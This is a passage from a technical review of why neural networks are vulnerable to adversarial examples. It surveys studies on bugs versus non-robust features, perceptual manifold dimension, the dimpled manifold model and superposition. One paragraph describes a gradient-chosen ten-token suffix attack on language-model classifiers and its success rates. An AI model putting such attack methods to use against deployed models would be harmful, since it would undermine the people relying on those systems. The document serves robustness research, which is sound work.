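The table compares their CIFAR-10 results for standard training and sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains against the worst small change to the weights. Attacks with a score below 0.10 count as bugs.

| Limit on the attack | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: share of bugs | Sharpness-aware: robust accuracy | Sharpness-aware: share of bugs |
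|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Weak attacks on the standard network mostly exploit bugs, and strong ones almost never do. Bugs still exist at 8/255, where Nakkiran's attack found them for nearly every image, but the standard attack follows the gradient, which favours shared features once the limit is large enough to change them. Adversarial training gave some protection against both attacks that exploit bugs and attacks that exploit shared features. Against the adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 exploited bugs, and the share did not fall to 3.5% until 32/255.

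A low score is good evidence of a bug, because Crawford and colleagues confirmed that a network learns nothing useful from perturbations designed not to transfer. A high score is weaker evidence of a useful feature, because all five networks had the same design, training method and training images, and a shared optimiser bias could also produce it. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir found that a single perturbation could flip the predictions for most of the training points even though the labels were random and no feature could predict them.

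Random disturbances usually undo adversarial examples designed not to transfer, but rarely undo ordinary ones. Crawford and colleagues perturbed images by up to 16/255, then randomly mirrored, cropped, rotated and recoloured them. The network still gave the attacker's label to 95.1% of the ordinary examples, but to only 3.9% of those designed not to transfer. It classified 85.7% of the non-transferring examples correctly. The popular idea that fragile solutions fail to tolerate noise therefore describes these examples, or bugs, fairly well, but not the ordinary attacks, which use shared features.

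The loss also curves sharply around a bug, which led Crawford and colleagues to test sharpness-aware minimisation. Other researchers had suggested that this method improves robustness by encouraging networks to learn more robust features. To check, Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that changed the shared features enough to fool the network. Its average Euclidean length was 0.38 after both standard training and sharpness-aware minimisation, and 1.61 after adversarial training. They conclude that sharpness-aware minimisation removes bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before. This would explain why it helps against very weak attacks but does almost nothing against attacks of 5/255 or above.

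### Fragile features in the rebuilt images

Later tests found less robustness in networks trained on rebuilt images, especially in the maximum norm. Li, Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure 18.93% robust accuracy at a Euclidean length of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. They report 12.37% for a maximum-norm limit of 4/255. In Crawford and colleagues' version of the experiment, robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255 but 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

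Li, Wang and colleagues inferred that robust features are not enough and that the model itself must have further weaknesses. Crawford and colleagues found that bugs, one possible weakness, accounted for less than 10% of the successful attacks at 8/255. Instead, the network had learned non-robust features again. When they used it to rebuild the images a second time, the results looked more like images rebuilt from a standard network than from a robust one. Their explanation is that a robust network combines many fragile patterns into robust features, so images that contain the robust features also contain the fragile patterns.

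This weakens the argument that the rebuilt images show standard training is not at fault. By construction, the adversarially trained network responds to each rebuilt image almost as it does to the original, so it should fit the rebuilt training set about as well as the original one. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, that network had 70.90% robust accuracy against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.5, while the network produced by standard training on the rebuilt images had 21.85%. A much more robust solution was therefore available, and it was also more accurate on ordinary test images. If it fits the rebuilt images as closely as the standard-trained network does, this is an example of the middle version on data derived from real photographs.

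## Measurements of trained networks, including large ones

Training photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images. If training doesn't constrain a network's outputs on the rest, the trained network should confidently label huge numbers of images that no person would recognise. Salvatore and colleagues searched for such images and measured how widely they vary.

### What a network confidently calls a cat

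They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To find a member of the "cat" set, they start from random static, with each pixel value drawn independently between 0 and 1. They then change the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", until it passes 0.9. Any pixel value that leaves the 0-to-1 range is reset to the nearest limit. They repeat this search from fresh static to collect about a million images.

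They used two measures of dimension. The participation ratio compares the variances λⱼ of the images along their D principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_{j=1}^{D}\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\lambda_j^2}$$

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If one direction has 100 times the variance of each of 99 others, the ratio is only 3.9. The second measure compares the distances from each image to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the sample. In many dimensions these distances are almost equal, with a median ratio of 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. With a limited sample, this method underestimates high dimensions, so its estimates for the networks are lower bounds.

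Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a participation ratio of about 10 and a nearest-neighbour dimension of about 20. The perceptual manifolds of the standard network, which has 0.0% robust accuracy, have a participation ratio of about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, and a nearest-neighbour dimension of at least 500. Images sampled from these manifolds look like static to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call this mismatch in dimension exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

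The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on the starting points. A million images of pure static would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the images that the network classifies as cats vary almost exactly as the static did before the search changed it. A small change to almost any static image seems enough to make the network confidently classify it as a cat, or as a member of any other class. One would expect this if the loss placed no constraint on static, but the sample covers only the part of the "cat" set near static.

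### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions must come close to every image. In their simplified model, the perceptual manifold is a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big(0,\;\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big)^2$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, and the ellipsoid cannot reduce it in the D − d directions in which it has no extent. With 20 dimensions, the first term is 509, which is a distance of 22.6, about as far apart as two random images. With 3,060 dimensions, it is 2. The second term allows for the ellipsoid's limited size. In their simulation, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to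 about 50 for those that extend in every direction.

Earlier geometric arguments, such as that of Gilmer and colleagues, rely on the dimension of the data, which training cannot change, whereas the dimension of a perceptual manifold depends on training. The ellipsoid model explains why this dimension matters, but it does not produce adversarial examples of the usual size, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the length of the longest perturbation allowed at 8/255.

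High dimension does not always make a classifier fragile, either. On Nakkiran's black and white squares, a classifier that depends only on average brightness divides the space of images into two halves, each with all 3,072 dimensions. Random static lies close to the boundary between them, but the squares are very far from it. Salvatore and colleagues therefore repeated their search from photographs instead of static. Across their networks, the distance from photographs to the "truck" set closely followed the distance from static and was slightly shorter.

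### Eighteen networks of differing robustness

If high dimension causes fragility, more robust networks should have perceptual manifolds that have fewer dimensions and lie farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracy ranges from zero to 73.71%. The squared distance from a random image rose from almost zero to about 600 as the dimension fell. They found the same trends on ImageNet.

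Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250 and a nearest-neighbour dimension of about 150, far above the figures for photographs. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples looked like static. Recognisable animals appeared only in samples from the most robust networks. One of these, with 71.07% robust accuracy, produced a horse, a dog and a deer from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

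These correlations do not establish that high dimension causes the fragility, because adversarial training could independently make a network robust and shrink its perceptual manifolds. Testing for causation would require reducing the dimension by other means and then attacking the network. The results for dimension and distance also come from the same searches. When a small change to the static is enough, the sampled images stay close to static and their participation ratio is automatically high, so the second pattern adds little independent support to the first.

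The 0.9 threshold also complicates the comparison. Standard networks often give their correct answers on test images a probability of at least 0.95, while robust ones typically give 0.6 to 0.7. The same threshold therefore includes most ordinary photographs for a standard network but excludes many for a robust one, which may make the robust network's sets look smaller.

An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite relationship. In networks that were more accurate, or more robust to corrupted images, the set of images assigned to each class had a higher dimension. The study estimated dimension by taking random flat slices through the space of images and searching each slice for an image of a chosen class. The larger the class's set, the fewer dimensions a slice needs before the search succeeds. For an accurate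 CIFAR-10 network, this method also gave every class more than 3,000 dimensions. Both studies can be right, because robustness to corruption is different from robustness to attack, but lower dimension does not always mean more robustness.

### A different objective and far more data

CLIP was trained on a very large collection of images paired with captions rather than with labels from a fixed list. It turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for matching pairs. Salvatore and colleagues defined its perceptual manifold for a caption as all images whose similarity to the caption is at least 0.6. This threshold is strict, because a real photograph typically scores about 0.3 against a simple caption and white noise scores about 0.25.

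The participation ratio was 2,650 for the caption "a photo of a cat" with images of CIFAR-10's size. At CLIP's full image size of 150,528 values, it was above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", but about 20 for real photographs of such scenes. A string of random letters gave a set of about the same dimension as a meaningful caption, and all the samples looked like noise.

CLIP gave noise higher scores than real photographs despite its greater scale and different objective. That objective also has no worst-case term, so the weak version of the claim covers CLIP. The measurement does not show how CLIP's robustness changed as its training data grew; that requires comparing models of different sizes.

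### Whether scale is enough

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used visible changes, such as geometric masks, added objects, corruption and artistic renderings, and chose them without access to the models' gradients. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly. This rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training images and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size. Larger models tended to have more training data, so each figure partly reflects the effect of the other factor.

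The failure rate falls very slowly as training data grows. If the trend continued in a straight line, the rate would reach zero at around 4 × 10¹⁷ images. How people select the data also seems to matter. The best model, DINOv2-G, learned from a curated collection and failed on 10.3% of the changed images. Two SigLIP models did slightly worse, though they were trained on about 155 times as much data. These results are encouraging for visible changes, but they do not measure robustness to small worst-case perturbations.

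In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) applied a stronger attack to language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights, which they had turned into text classifiers. The attack added ten tokens, chosen using gradients, to the end of each text. On film reviews, it succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to judge whether one word is longer than another, larger models did no better under attack, although accuracy on unaltered text rose with size from 87.6% to 96.0%. A second family of models, Qwen2.5, also gave mixed results.

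Ordinary training at greater scale can therefore improve robustness, but not reliably. Ten extra tokens are easy to see, so they are only loosely comparable to imperceptible changes to a photograph. The largest of these models is also small by 2026 standards. The results do not test Christiano's prediction, which combined scale with adversarial training.

### A boundary that clings to the images

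The perceptual manifold study measures how much of the space a network assigns to each class, but it does not explain how training places the boundary so close to photographs. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In their model, photographs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. This surface can be pictured as a horizontal sheet with cats and dogs scattered over it. The network's random starting boundary is well above the sheet, so the network gives every picture the same label. Training pulls the boundary down wherever a picture has the wrong label, until the boundary lies close to the whole sheet. In a slower second phase, the boundary bends slightly below the cats and slightly above the dogs, leaving shallow dimples.

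The dimples can stay shallow because the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary by moving a picture of a cat slightly off the sheet, which doesn't make it look any more like a dog. In Shamir and colleagues' experiments with two and three input values, plots of the boundary show both phases. On CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance was already small before training, as the theorems about random networks would suggest. It fell quickly during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated.

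They also compared attacks along the surface with attacks off it. To approximate the surface near each image, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. Perturbations confined to directions off the surface were only 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones. Perturbations along the surface had to be several times longer. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 1.87 in length, compared with 0.305 off the surface, and some visibly changed a plane into a bird.

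Any severe restriction makes an attack harder, so this may not be strong evidence that the surface is special. Fawzi and colleagues found that an attacker limited to m random directions out of d needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. The last two columns of the table compare that prediction with the effect of restricting the attack to the surface.

| Dataset | Directions along the surface | Increase predicted for random directions | Increase measured along the surface |
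|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 times | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 times | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 times | 5.7 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where restricting the attacker to the surface hindered it more than a restriction to random directions should. So these networks may be fragile off the surface mainly because most directions lie off it, and not because training made them unusually sensitive there.

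The dimpled manifold is a proposed mechanism for the training explanation. The loss measures the network's outputs only on the surface where the data lie, so training can use the other directions in any way that makes fitting easier. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* proves a version of this for flat surfaces, but the sensitivity in that proof remains from the random initial weights, whereas in Shamir and colleagues' account it develops during training.

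The paper on flat surfaces changed the suspected cause directly. It reduced MNIST digits to 32 directions and trained three-layer networks whose first layer started from smaller and smaller weights. Smaller starting weights moved the boundary farther away in directions off the surface and increased the length of unrestricted attacks, but hardly affected attacks along the surface. The data and the loss stayed the same, so this supports the middle version of the claim. Real photographs are less clear-cut because they vary at least slightly in most directions. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the remaining 5% is spread over the other directions.

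Shamir and colleagues also explain the wrong-label experiment by Ilyas and colleagues geometrically. In their explanation, the attack moves each cat image across the boundary to the dog side and each dog image to the cat side, and the new labels match the new sides. A new network trained on these images has to put its boundary in nearly the same place as the first network did, so it classifies ordinary cats and dogs correctly. Shamir and colleagues do not think this contradicts the account based on non-robust features.

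### More features than dimensions

The way a network stores information may be another mechanism. Suppose a layer with 20 units represents 100 features, each as a direction in the layer's 20-dimensional space. At most 20 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so some of the features must overlap. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works well when only a few features are present at a time, because the overlaps then cause little interference.

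An attacker can activate many features slightly at once. If there are 100 features and each pair of directions overlaps by 0.2, changing 99 of them by 0.05 each, with the right signs, changes the reading of the remaining feature by 0.99, about as much as if that feature had gone from absent to present.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) found that the vulnerability of small networks to adversarial attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and that this vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

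Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment using networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. When features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and generally became more fragile. Adversarial training then reduced both the fragility and the number of features stored per dimension. In one pair of networks, the standard network had twice the average interference of the robust one. But robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

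Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a realistic image network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on 18-layer ImageNet networks. These autoencoders reconstruct a network's internal responses from a small number of features. They worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. But this could be a side effect of adversarial training, because a network that no longer uses non-robust features has fewer features to store, whether or not interference caused the original fragility. In the last stage of a network, attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones, which is consistent with an attack that exploits interference.

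Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the attacks themselves. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network has to squeeze this evidence into m dimensions. If W is the matrix that does the squeezing and wⱼ is the direction from which the network reads class j, the best Euclidean attack from class j to class t is

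$$\delta\;\propto\;W^{\top}(w_t-w_j)$$

The attack changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with the difference between wₜ and wⱼ, including classes unrelated to either. Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this formula, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. Attacks also transferred between networks with similar feature arrangements. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

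Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when the network had as many dimensions as classes. Ordinary training, with no worst-case term in the loss, was enough to make this network robust. The narrower networks are fragile partly because they have too few dimensions, since seven classes cannot have perpendicular directions in two dimensions. To that extent, superposition is a rival explanation to non-robust training, because a robust network of the same size may not exist.

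They then put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predict an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target.

| Width of the layer (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | Correlation between predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

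The correlation concerns the pattern of an attack's side effects, not the size of the perturbation it needs. The overlaps predict very little at a width of 10, where each class can have its own dimension. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have much wider final layers and are still fragile, so interference between class directions is unlikely to be the main cause of their fragility. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a strong penalty on the weights can create a similar bottleneck without a narrow layer, and that superposition may also occur in earlier layers. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for fragility but not necessary.

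Superposition fits the training explanation well when a network's capacity leaves more than one way to store its features. Gorton and Lewis suggest, as an intuition rather than a derivation, that ordinary training limits the average interference between features while adversarial training limits the worst case. Storing an extra feature improves the average loss if the features it overlaps with are rarely present, and the loss has no term for an attacker who activates them all together. Gorton and Lewis's small adversarially trained networks had the same number of units as the standard ones, so the training objective made a difference even when capacity was limited.

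### Small perturbations and people

Salvatore and colleagues use photographs to stand in for the images that people would confidently assign to a class. That set is certainly larger, since it also includes drawings, for example, and photographs with faint static, which can vary in all 3,072 directions. The gap between 10 and 3,060 is therefore a comparison of a network with a collection of photographs, not directly with human perception.

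Tests on people are small but support the same conclusion. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six participants pictures from ten classes under a geometric mask. The participants' average accuracy stayed above 93% even under the heaviest mask, while the accuracy of most of the tested models often dropped sharply under the lightest. For small perturbations, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated human accuracy to be 90% at 8/255, and Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations computed against robust networks can change what people report seeing. People are thus much less fragile than standard networks under attacks computed against networks, but not immune.
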